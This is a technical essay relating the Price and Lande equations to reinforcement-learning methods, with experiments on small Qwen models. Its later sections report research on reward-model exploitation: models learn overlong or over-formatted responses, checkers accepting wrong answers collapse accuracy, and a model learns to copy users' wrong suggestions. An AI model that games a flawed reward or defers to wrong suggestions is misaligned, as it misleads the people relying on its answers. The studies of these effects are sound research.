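The ordinary gradient can also succeed in a complex game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for the real-time strategy game Generals.io with plain policy gradients, using only wins and losses as rewards. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on a public server. The program played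 better with a running average of the network's parameters than with the latest parameters, although this is not the average policy that game theory requires. The ordinary gradient does recover rare actions slowly, but this need not prevent strong play.

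## Does the correspondence hold when whole models are selected instead of actions?

The Price equation corresponds more directly to selection among whole models than to selection among one model's actions. If each model leaves exact copies of itself, the mean parameters change by the covariance between relative fitness and the parameters, which is the equation's selection term. An ordinary training run has only one set of parameters, so this covariance is zero. Comparing such a run with natural selection requires either taking the limit of very small mutations or substituting a matrix for the missing variation.

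### Evolution strategies and Lande's equation

Let each type be a model with its own parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the model's average reward over all its responses. Suppose first that θ is a single parameter, normally distributed across the population with mean m and variance σ². The population's average reward, R̄, then depends on m.

The derivation of REINFORCE still applies, with models in place of actions and m in place of the policy's parameters. The logarithm of the normal density is −(θ − m)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the score function for m is (θ − m)/σ². Hence

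∇R̄ = E[R(θ) × (θ − m)/σ²] = Cov(R, θ)/σ²

Evolution strategies are algorithms that estimate this gradient. They draw several parameter vectors around m, measure the reward of each and move m accordingly. They never differentiate the reward, so they suit the problems Jaćimović describes, in which the gradient of the objective is difficult or impossible to calculate.

The Fisher information for m is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is σ² times the ordinary one, which equals Cov(R, θ). If reward is relative fitness, this covariance is the selection term of the Price equation with θ as the trait.

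As an example, suppose that half of the models have a parameter of −0.2 and half have 0.2, so the mean is zero and the variance is 0.04. If relative fitness is 1 + 3θ, the two kinds of model have relative fitnesses of 0.4 and 1.6. Their shares become 0.2 and 0.8, and the new mean is

0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.12

The covariance is 3 × 0.04, which is also 0.12. Dividing by the variance gives 3, the slope of the fitness function. In a normal population, a linear fitness function would be negative for models with parameters below −1/3. If fitness is instead proportional to exp(3θ), the mean still moves by exactly 0.12 and the population stays normal with the same variance.

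Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height that vary continuously, has used the same formula since the 1970s. Lande's equation, named after the biologist Russell Lande, gives the change in the mean of several traits over one generation:

change in mean = G × ∇ log(mean fitness)

G is the covariance matrix of the heritable variation in the traits, and the gradient is taken with respect to the traits' means. The equation follows from the score function. When the traits are normally distributed, the gradient of mean fitness is G⁻¹ times the covariance of fitness and traits. Dividing by mean fitness and multiplying by G leaves Cov(w, trait), the selection term.

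With several traits, the covariance matrix can change the direction of evolution as well as its speed. Suppose two traits have variances of 0.04 and 0.09 and a covariance of 0.01, and the gradient is 3 for the first trait and zero for the second. The means then rise by 0.12 and 0.03. The second trait doesn't affect fitness, but it increases because it tends to be high in models where the first is high.

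Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. Otwinowski and LaMont calculate how quickly this happens near a fitness peak. If the slope at the starting mean is 3 and the curvature is 10, the peak is 0.3 away. A normal population with an initial variance of 0.04 moves 0.086 in one unit of time, and its variance falls to 0.029. After ten units it has moved 0.24 and its variance is 0.008. Given enough time it would reach the peak, although a real population can run out of distinct variants first. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, would reach the peak in one step.

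Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they draw a new set of models at every step. One widely used version, CMA-ES, also adjusts the covariance matrix of the draws. According to Frank, it varies parameters more in directions where performance curves gently and less where it curves sharply. Biological mutation has no mechanism for matching its direction to the shape of the fitness surface.

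### How selection among models changes their actions

A population of models can follow the replicator equation even if their actions do not. Suppose we have many copies of the three-action policy from the earlier examples, and their logits vary independently with the same small variance. A model's average reward changes with its logits at rates of −0.28, 0.12 and 0.16, so Cov(R, θ) is the variance times those three numbers.

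Selection among the models therefore moves their mean logits along the ordinary policy gradient, so B gains more probability than C, as in REINFORCE. For the actions to follow the replicator equation, the logits of rare actions would have to vary more across models than those of common actions. If each logit's variance were inversely proportional to the action's probability, the mean logits would move in proportion to the advantages, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6.

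REINFORCE and evolution strategies can thus estimate the same gradient, REINFORCE by comparing different actions of one model and evolution strategies by comparing different models. The two gradients match only if the models are similar enough for reward to be nearly linear across them. When the models vary more, evolution strategies follow a smoothed version of the reward, averaged over nearby parameters.

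### The small-mutation limit

Selection can also follow a gradient without a large population, if each new mutant competes only with its parent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple procedure of this kind. It starts with one neural network and creates a mutant by adding an independent normal random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter. If the mutant's loss (a measure of its error) is no higher than the parent's, the mutant replaces the parent. If the loss is higher by ΔU, it does so with probability exp(−βΔU), so a larger β makes selection stricter.

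With a single parameter, suppose that the loss has slope g. A small mutation ε changes the loss by about gε. Half of all mutations lower the loss, and these always survive. The other half survive with probability of about 1 − β|gε|. If every mutation survived, steps in the two directions would cancel on average. The rejection of some harmful mutations leaves

average step = −(βσ²/2) × g

On average, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, but individual steps scatter around that average with a variance of about σ². If β is 1, σ is 0.01 and the slope is 3, the average step is 0.00015 and the scatter has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The accumulated drift therefore takes about 4,400 proposals to match the accumulated scatter.

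If β is infinite, no harmful mutation survives. The average step then has length σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. It still points in the direction of steepest descent.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the infinite-β version on a 90-parameter network that learned to reproduce a sine wave. They compared the average of 1,000 independent runs with the corresponding form of gradient descent, whose step length doesn't depend on the slope. The two agreed closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters, while individual runs fluctuated around them. Each run proposed ten million mutations with a standard deviation of about 2.5 millionths. Larger mutations made the agreement worse. The correspondence also appeared in a deep network with the same rule.

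The result depends little on the exact survival rule. It holds for small mutations if they are equally likely in every direction and a mutant's chance of survival rises with its fitness advantage. Each mutation that points to one side of the gradient then has a mirror image that points to the other side and has the same effect on fitness. The sideways movements cancel on average, leaving a step along the gradient. The same argument applies to a larger population if each mutation either spreads to every member or disappears before the next one arises.

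If mutations are more common in some directions than others, the average step is biased towards them. Otwinowski and LaMont find that when mutations are rare and selection is strong, the covariance matrix of mutations replaces the population's covariance matrix in Lande's equation.

The symmetry argument also applies to almost any local trial-and-error method that prefers improvements. The gradient is the only special direction in this set-up, so such a method will follow it on average, even if it does not resemble evolution in any other way.

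The procedure also differs from stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which calculates the gradient on a random batch of examples. The noise in that method comes from the choice of examples, so it can affect several parameters together. If two parameters rise or fall together on every example, stochastic gradient descent always moves them together, whereas independent mutations don't link them in this way. The size of the step can differ too. Gradient descent takes a step proportional to the slope, but with infinite β the average step has a fixed length. Whitelam and colleagues avoid this difference in step size when β is finite.

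The derivation also assumes that mutations are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, whereas stochastic gradient descent is useful in practice partly because it works with larger steps. A larger mutation's success depends on the actual change in loss, which is affected by curvature, while a gradient step of any size is computed only from the slope at the current parameters.

One reply is that stochastic gradient descent belongs to a broad family of methods, so a different step size need not exclude mutation and selection. Engineers routinely use variants such as Adam, which uses averages of past gradients to adjust the step for each parameter. Testing parent and mutant in a random sample of situations could also make the noise more like that of stochastic gradient descent. But in the finite-β procedure, this sampling noise would be proportional to σ², while the independent noise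 from mutation would be proportional to σ and would still dominate for small mutations.

This reply is enough to support a claim about the average direction of change, but not conclusions about how fast a method learns or which of several solutions it reaches, because gradient methods already differ from one another in both. Searching by mutation also becomes less efficient as the number of parameters grows. With a million parameters and infinite β, the average step is 0.4σ long, while the random movement in a typical step is about 700σ long.

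### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank extends the comparison to methods that train a single model. His force-metric-bias law gives the change in the mean parameters as

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M is a matrix that rescales it. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current slope, such as those from momentum, and the noise ξ averages to zero.

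Frank starts with the two terms of the Price equation, Cov(w, θ) + E[wΔθ], for a population of parameter vectors θ with relative fitness w, and fits w as a linear function of θ by least squares. The first term then equals Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the parameters and f is the vector of slopes. This is exact for any population, because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the parameters.

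The second term, Cov(w, Δθ) + E[Δθ], covers changes to the models themselves. Frank calls it the bias. In the example with parameters of −0.2 and 0.2, suppose the fitter models also shift to 0.22 when copied. The average of Δθ is 0.01 and its covariance with relative fitness is 0.006, so the bias is 0.016. The mean parameter therefore moves by 0.12 + 0.016 = 0.136. Frank adds the noise term separately.

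The last step is the limit described earlier, in which all the parameter vectors converge on one. The fitted slopes become the gradient, and because the covariance matrix shrinks to zero, Frank allows M to come from another source. Different choices then give familiar methods:

| Method | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Changes in transmission |
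| Gradient descent | Learning rate, the same in every direction | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the local curvature | None |
| Natural gradient | Inverse of the Fisher information matrix | None |
| Adam | A scale for each parameter, based on past gradients | Momentum |

Frank justifies the replacement by pointing out that the change in the mean depends on the population only through quantities such as M and f, so the individual shares are not needed once these are known. But this shows only that two processes with the same M and f move the mean equally far. In a population, M is measured from the existing variants, and selection cannot move the mean in a direction in which they do not vary. In gradient descent, an engineer chooses M, and the model can move in a direction in which no alternative model has been tried.

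For any step that goes even partly uphill, some valid metric M turns the gradient into that step, and the bias term b can account for any other step. The formula therefore restricts what a training method may do only once M and b are fixed independently of the step they are meant to describe.

The Fisher information matrix is hard to define for whole models because calculating it requires a probability distribution. A policy gives a distribution over its actions, but a single parameter vector doesn't give one over alternative parameter vectors, so Frank has to assign weights to hypothetical models. He suggests weights that rise exponentially with performance, which make the matrix an average of the curvature over parameter space, and acknowledges that the choice is arbitrary.

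### Training methods as paths through a population

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law classifies training methods without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them. He also criticises Frank for adding a noise term without deriving it from genetic drift (chance changes in a population).

Grimmer begins with a large asexual population in which a genotype is a list of continuous numbers. The fitness of a genotype doesn't depend on how common it or any other genotype is. Mutations are normally distributed, with the same variance μ² in every direction. He then follows a lineage, a group of individuals and their descendants, whose genotypes have a normal distribution with a small variance V. After one generation,

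new mean = old mean + V × ∇ log(fitness)

new variance = V + μ²

The mean of a lineage moves along the gradient of log fitness, with the lineage's variance as the learning rate. A lineage that starts from a single individual has no variance at first, so selection does not move its mean in the first generation. The learning rate is μ² in the second generation and 2μ² in the third.

The approximation fails once the variance is too large, so Grimmer continues with a randomly chosen part of the lineage that has a smaller variance. The mean of this part differs from the mean of the whole by a random amount, which is the drift. Its variance must be

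noise variance = μ² − (new V − old V)

For example, suppose that V is 0.04, μ² is 0.001 and the next generation is to have a variance of 0.03. The noise variance is then 0.011, so its standard deviation is about 0.105. If the slope of log fitness is 3, selection moves the mean by 0.12, so drift and selection are similar in size. A constant learning rate requires a noise variance of μ². The learning rate can't rise by more than μ² per generation, because the noise variance can't be negative.

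Following every part of the population in this way, and weighting each by its growth, would reproduce the evolution of the whole. The final result therefore doesn't depend on how the population is divided, and V can have a different value in each direction. Grimmer uses this freedom to reinterpret many training methods, including approximations of Newton's method and the natural gradient, as paths that lineages could take. For this to work, the methods must include the prescribed noise, and V must not depend on the gradient at the current step.

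This gives the metric a biological meaning that it lacks in Frank's single-model case, because V is the variance of an actual group. But the person running the simulation still chooses the group, and Grimmer acknowledges that the whole population need not have a matching covariance matrix. In an extreme case, the group is a single individual in each generation. Each lineage's path is then a random walk without selection, and selection appears only in how many descendants each lineage leaves. The theory therefore shows that a noisy training method can trace one lineage's path through an evolving population, but it doesn't show that the whole population moves the same way.

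Standard Adam does not fit the theory, because its momentum can keep the parameters moving when the gradient is zero. In Grimmer's population, only drift could move a lineage in that situation. His modified version, Adam-DLS, uses past gradients to increase the variance in previously successful directions. The added variance strengthens the response to a current gradient but does not move the parameters when the gradient is zero. Adam-DLS also adjusts step sizes one step later and adds the prescribed noise.

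Grimmer tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter problem in which a narrow, curved ridge leads to a peak. Gradient ascent with noise made little progress. The sharp curvature across the ridge limited its learning rate to about 0.000003, while the mutation variance was 0.0001, so it mostly wandered at random. Adam with noise and Adam-DLS both solved the problem. The changes to Adam therefore did not prevent it from following a narrow ridge, but a two-parameter problem provides little evidence about training large neural networks.

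### Models that design their successors

In all these cases, offspring resemble their parents or differ from them by small random changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers programs that write their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents. Humans determine each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its successors receive. The possible programs form an infinite tree, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

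Mean fitness need not rise in this model, because the transmission term can outweigh selection. Suppose half the programs have fitness 1 and half have fitness 3, so the mean is 2. Selection alone would raise the mean by 0.5. If every successor has half the fitness of its parent, the transmission term is −1.25 and the mean falls to 1.25. In Harris's simplest example, each program has only one possible successor, so there are no alternatives to select among and fitness can decline towards zero.

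Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest level the programs can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which starts a line of identical descendants. Successful designs can then persist and spread even if most new designs are worse.

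## How well do the equations describe reinforcement learning on language models?

The equations describe short training runs on small language models fairly well, and they usually give the right direction of change. In the most demanding test so far, a covariance measured before training explained about two thirds of the change in the format and length of a model's answers. Forecasts of answer quality were less reliable. They ranked a set of changes to the reward correctly over the first 30 training steps, but by step 200 the actual ranking was nearly the opposite.

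Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a law for how GRPO changes the share of wrong answers and compares it with training on programming problems. Soubki and colleagues apply the Price equation to changes in behaviour that have already happened. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a covariance similar to the one in the Price equation to predict changes before training starts.

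### The share of wrong answers under GRPO

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt. Each response's standardised advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which every response is either right or wrong.

Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and suppose that the policy has a single parameter, the logit ln(p/(1 − p)). The score function is then 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. If g(right) and g(wrong) are the average standardised advantages of the two kinds of answer, the average of advantage times score is

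p × g(wrong) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × g(right) × (−p) = −p(1 − p) × (g(right) − g(wrong))

Multiplied by the learning rate η, this is the speed at which the logit moves. A small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = −η × [p(1 − p)]² × (g(right) − g(wrong))

With standardised advantage as fitness, the replicator equation would instead give

dp/dt = −η × p(1 − p) × (g(right) − g(wrong))

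The extra factor of p(1 − p) arises because GRPO builds on the ordinary gradient, in which an action's probability enters twice. This factor never changes the direction of learning, but it slows learning on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If the rewards contain no mistakes, the model improves about 127 times more slowly on a prompt it answers correctly 1 per cent of the time than on one it answers correctly half the time. Under the replicator equation, it would improve five times more slowly.

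In practice, rewards do contain mistakes. Developers often score a program by running it against a set of tests, and the tests may accept a faulty program or reject a sound one. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the fraction of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer 0, right answers earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, σ. Hence

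g(right) − g(wrong) = (TPR − FPR)/σ

and the law becomes

dp/dt = −η × (TPR − FPR)/σ × [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right except TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of that difference determines the outcome. If right answers pass more often than wrong ones, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If both pass equally often, the reward carries no information about correctness, and only chance differences between the sampled responses move the policy. If wrong answers pass more often, they receive more reward on average, and training makes them more common until nearly all answers are wrong. The law therefore implies that, as long as TPR exceeds FPR, even frequent checker errors only slow learning.

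With a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the share of wrong answers would settle between zero and one, where the penalty balances the reward. This share would be higher than the reference policy's if the checker is misleading and lower if the checker is informative.

### A test with unreliable checkers

Rad and colleagues tested the law by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and another 594 for validation, and sampled eight responses per prompt. To control the checker's reliability, they ran the real tests and then flipped some of the results at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and they averaged five runs for each setting.

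The original model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. The table shows how much training changed that figure, in percentage points. The last column shows the speed the law gives at the start of training for a prompt of average difficulty, scaled to match the first row. It is only a rough guide, because prompts differ in difficulty and the speed changes as the model learns.

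| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | TPR − FPR | Observed change | Change implied by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | +5.8 | +4.1 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −12.6 | −0.5 |

In every row, accuracy changed in the direction the law predicts, and it barely moved when the checker was uninformative. The predicted size of the change is roughly right for informative checkers but far off for the misleading one, which reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent. The law predicts that learning with this checker is at most about a tenth as fast as with a perfect one, whatever the prompt's difficulty, yet accuracy fell by more than the perfect checker raised it.

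Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. As a model gets worse, it may write responses that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these a reward of zero even if they were heading toward a right answer, which lowers TPR further. If so, the collapse involves a process the law doesn't include.

The kind of mistake matters too. Of the two checkers with a difference of 0.3, the one that rejected 70 per cent of right answers did less harm than the one that accepted 70 per cent of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but by those formulas the checker that never rejects a right answer should do better, and it did worse. The law does predict the observed order at the start of learning. When the checker accepts no wrong answers and few right ones, rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it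 magnifies each reward.

These results are weak evidence for the exact form of the law. Almost any method that makes better-rewarded answers more common would improve with an informative checker and get worse with a misleading one. With the same standardised advantages, the replicator equation also gives the same ratios between the speeds for different checkers on a given prompt, because the extra factor p(1 − p) does not depend on the checker. Testing that factor would require comparing prompts of different difficulty. The runs were also too short to show whether a faulty but informative checker leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one. When they ended, accuracy ranged from 14.6 to 20.8 per cent.

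### Why responses become less varied

Most prompts have several right answers and many wrong ones. Rad and colleagues extend their law to this case by giving each recurring kind of answer its own logit. Under the extended law, the right answer that starts out most common eventually displaces the other right answers, even though they all earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved the same effect for the ordinary gradient. Among wrong answers, the most common ones lose probability fastest, so the probability that remains on wrong answers spreads out evenly. The replicator equation predicts neither effect, since types with equal fitness keep the same ratio. The programming experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not test this part of the theory.

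Entropy measures the variety of a policy's responses. It is the average of −ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of response a, and it is zero if the policy always gives the same response. If −ln π(a) is the trait, the Price equation gives the exact change in entropy in one step:

change in entropy = −Cov(w, ln π) − KL(new policy‖old policy)

Here w is each response's growth factor, which is its new probability divided by its old one. The last part is the transmission term, which exists because the trait depends on the policy. This term is negligible for a small step, so entropy falls if responses that are already common gain the most.

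In the three-action example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the actions with higher rewards are rare, so entropy rises at first under the natural gradient, at a rate of about 0.46. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the best action would already be common, and entropy would fall at the same initial rate.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula of this kind for the choice of each token, with the advantage in place of the growth factor. For the ordinary gradient, the change in entropy is proportional to minus the covariance between a token's log-probability and the product of its probability and its advantage. They found that this covariance stayed positive for most of training, which explains the steady fall in entropy they observed.

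Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve in which performance rises as entropy falls, with a ceiling where entropy is zero. A model that becomes too predictable stops producing alternatives, so it has little left to learn from. They slowed the fall in entropy by restricting updates on the small number of tokens with the highest covariance.

### Accounting for changes in traits

Training can also change behaviour that the reward ignores. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and illustrate it with a simulation of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible actions. Every action had a hidden quality that affected its reward, and some also had a trait that had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common if it tended to occur in high-quality actions, and less common if in low-quality ones.

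They then looked for the effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. It answered arithmetic questions with four options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five of the six conditions, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B", which was right with a probability of 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent. The sixth condition had no suggestions. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

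The trait was how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model's answers. Soubki and colleagues took 512 new questions and wrote two versions of each, with different wrong suggestions. For example, if the right answer is D, one version might suggest A and the other B. They measured how much more often the model chose A when the prompt suggested A than when it suggested B. This difference is zero for a model that ignores suggestions and one for a model that always copies them.

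By the end of training, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. When suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or were absent in training, their influence stayed near zero. This pattern makes sense because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the average reward. The reward function had no term for suggestions, but following them raised reward during training. The trait therefore differs from the one in the simulation, which had no effect on reward.

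To apply the Price equation, Soubki and colleagues took responses from the model before each update and calculated each one's growth factor. They estimated the covariance between growth factor and trait, then summed the results over all 100 updates. Averaged over the three runs, the total differed from a separate, direct measurement by less than 0.033 in every condition.

With this growth factor, the Price equation holds by definition for an update by any algorithm, so that agreement doesn't show whether training resembles natural selection. The experiment tests whether a sample is large enough to estimate the covariance. About a thousand responses per update for each version of the questions were enough.

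### Traits inside the model

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed traits inside a model, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B-Base. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. The task was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Before training, they chose five features that tended to be active in correct responses, five that tended to be active in incorrect ones and five with almost no relation to correctness.

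The same text can produce different internal activity after a model changes, so the transmission term may not be zero. Soubki and colleagues first removed this term by training only the layers after the one they measured. In three runs of 20 updates, they compared the estimated and measured changes in the ten features related to correctness at every update. The correlation was 0.98, and the slope of the estimates against the measurements was 1.02, where perfect agreement would give 1.

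They then repeated the experiment with training in every layer, so that both terms of the Price equation could contribute. The transmission term was about 2 per cent of the measured change on average for features associated with wrong answers, and about 55 per cent for features associated with right answers.

In the first three updates of one run, for example, responses that activated one feature became more common, which raised the feature's average by about 0.10. The model also changed so that the same responses activated the feature less, which lowered the average by about 0.15. A researcher who measured only the total change, a fall of about 0.05, could have concluded that training selected against the feature.

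Sampling also limits the accuracy of these early estimates. The first updates changed some probabilities so much that a few responses dominated the calculation, and the 512 sampled responses were only as informative as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues therefore checked the two terms using new responses from the model before and after those updates. The signs agreed for this feature in all three runs, but some estimates for other features were clearly wrong.

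Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and features associated with incorrect answers generally became less active, which the definitions alone did not guarantee. The levelling-off after three to five updates did not follow from the initial correlations, and accuracy kept improving after it. Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting rather than forecasting, because each estimate needs the model that the update produced.

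### Forecasting changes before training

Wang and colleagues replace the growth factor with something available in advance. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where reward models often give high scores to long or heavily formatted responses, and developers edit the reward models to correct this. Wang and colleagues ask how such an edit will change what the trained model writes.

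Suppose the edit changes the reward of each response by Δr. If reward acts as a growth rate, the edit changes the average of any feature, such as the number of headers, by about

κ × Cov(feature, Δr)

The covariance is computed across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. The coefficient κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer can calculate the covariance by sampling responses from the current model and scoring them with the old and new reward models.

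This forecast can be wrong, because under the ordinary gradient a trait can fall despite a positive covariance with reward, as length did in the three-action example. How often this happens in a language model has to be measured. Wang and colleagues make their forecast before the update, whereas the growth factors that Soubki and colleagues use already include its result.

The experiment began with six versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model already trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained eight edited reward models, which differed in how much they favoured headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth, the control, kept the original preferences. They trained each of the six models for another 200 steps with each of the nine reward models, which made 54 runs. The training method was RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline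 is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues recorded the forecasts and most of their planned analyses before the first run.

They compared the covariance with a rival forecast based on how each feature affects the reward model's score. To measure that effect, they deleted a feature from a response, left the rest unchanged, and recorded the fall in the score. They then multiplied these changes in score by the covariances among the features. The two forecasts agree if the edit only raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount for each listed feature.

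With two of the edited reward models, many responses grew until they reached the length limit, so a rule set in advance excluded those two edits from the main analysis. The remaining six edits and four features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the forecast had the same sign in all six starting models, and all 20 signs were correct at the end of training. The rival forecast also got all 20 right, so the signs do not show which method is better.

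The covariance predicted the sizes of the changes better than the rival forecast did. For headers and bold text, list markers and length, it explained 82 per cent of the response to the edits, and the rival explained 50 per cent. Most of the gap came from length, where the covariance explained 84 per cent and the rival 7 per cent. Headers tend to occur in long responses, so an edit that favours headers also raises the reward of those responses. The covariance includes this effect, but a method based only on the value of each listed feature misses it. A trait changes according to its association with reward among the responses that the model actually gives, whether or not the trait causes the reward. When the two excluded edits were put back, the covariance explained 83 per cent of the response and the rival 15 per cent.

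The 82 per cent figure partly reflects fitting, because Wang and colleagues estimated κ for each feature from the same runs. A single κ for all three features worked equally well, which makes overfitting unlikely. But the forecast badly underestimated some changes. When an edit reduced the reward for headers, the number of headers fell two to three times as far as the covariance implied. The rival forecast also did better in one unplanned analysis, which left out length and used a single κ for the other four features.

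In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues applied the values of κ from these runs to new runs. They replaced the original reward model with three better ones, two based on Qwen and one on Llama, and continued training from three of the six starting models. The forecast gave the right sign for all seven changes that it predicted would go in the same direction in each starting model, and it explained 66 per cent of the response after 200 steps. When they re-estimated κ for both methods, the covariance explained 77 per cent and the rival forecast 30 per cent.

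The method also worked with GRPO. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so Wang and colleagues did the same to the rewards in the covariance. In runs from three starting models, the forecast predicted all 22 directions correctly and explained 75 per cent of the response.

### How long a forecast lasts

A covariance measured at the start of training describes the policy at that moment. As a feature increases under a new reward, the mix of common responses changes, and so does the covariance. This change in covariance mattered little for headers, lists and length over 200 steps, but a great deal for quality.

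Wang and colleagues measured quality with two stronger reward models that were not used in training. They subtracted the average of these two models' scores from the original reward model's score. The resulting gap is large when the original model scores a response higher than it deserves. The covariance of this gap with Δr predicts whether an edit will widen or narrow the gap.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost correctly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones). Over steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The edit with the best forecast reduced the reward for headers and raised it for list markers. Early in training it narrowed the gap slightly more than any other edit, by 0.03 standard deviations, but by the end it had widened the gap by 0.23, the most of the six. A short trial run would not have predicted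 the outcome any better, because the observed ranking also reversed between step 25 and step 200. The reversal appeared again when Wang and colleagues equalised the spread of the rewards, and again under GRPO.

The three better reward models narrowed the gap from the start, without a reversal, and their order at step 200 matched the forecast. Wang and colleagues note that none of them reduced the reward for headers, whereas the two edits that moved the policy furthest from its starting point did. The size of the predicted effects may also matter. Those of the six edits on the gap were very small, so later changes could easily outweigh them, while those of the better reward models were several times larger.

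In the runs that reversed, the gap tended to widen most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a new pair of reward models, one that favoured formatting more and one that favoured it less by the same amount. The policy moved further when the reward for formatting fell, but quality did not decline in step with the distance. They then measured the covariance again after 400 steps. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a weaker penalty, it had reversed, so the reward model designed to discourage formatting now encouraged it. Wang and colleagues do not know why. They recommend measuring the covariance again during training so that each forecast covers fewer steps.

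The long-term formula, which gives the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning, did not describe where the runs ended up. Under that formula, the response to an edit is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty, β, so quadrupling the penalty should cut the response to a quarter. In runs of 400 steps, it cut the final change in formatting only by about half, from 7.4 to 3.9 elements per response. The speed of the initial response hardly depended on the penalty, as expected if the early steps follow the covariance with reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that training contains an additional, unintended pull towards the starting policy, but a later test supported this only for edits that raised the reward for formatting.

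All these experiments used Qwen models with between half a billion and three billion parameters. Soubki and colleagues ran each condition three times, for 20 or 100 updates. Rad and colleagues ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps, on a single kind of task. The six starting models in the forecasting experiment all came from the same base model. The results therefore don't show whether a forecast would stay accurate for 200 steps in a much larger model, or in a run that lasts for thousands.

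Evidence from larger models is indirect. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 training set-ups, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on tasks whose answers could be checked automatically, and recorded the parameters and the log-probabilities that the models gave to the tokens of a fixed set of texts. Most of these numbers changed roughly linearly during training. By extrapolating the linear trends and regularly returning to real training, they reached the usual performance about six times faster.

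Such steady change would help a forecast based on the starting point stay accurate for longer. It also resembles the replicator equation with fixed rewards, under which the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes at a constant rate. But the study attributes the straight lines to noise in the rewards, which lets only the most frequent patterns accumulate. It also did not measure covariances between reward and traits. Finally, a steady change in log-probabilities does not make the average of a trait change steadily, because probabilities depend exponentially on their logarithms.

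## Does the Price equation explain a change or only record it?

On its own, the Price equation only records a change. Its two terms add up to the change in a trait's mean regardless of what caused that change, because the equation follows from the definitions of share, relative fitness and trait. Biologists largely accept this but disagree about whether the terms identify causes and whether a formula that no observation could contradict is useful.

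### The charge of tautology

In 2012, van Veelen and colleagues compared the Price equation to footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. The remark is always true, but it doesn't help anyone win. Nowak and Highfield called the equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". In his 2012 review, Frank replied that he had used the phrase "mathematical tautology" himself in 1995, before anyone else as far as he knew, and had not meant it as a criticism. Much of mathematics consists of rewriting quantities in equivalent forms, which is worthwhile if it simplifies later calculations or reveals a hidden relationship.

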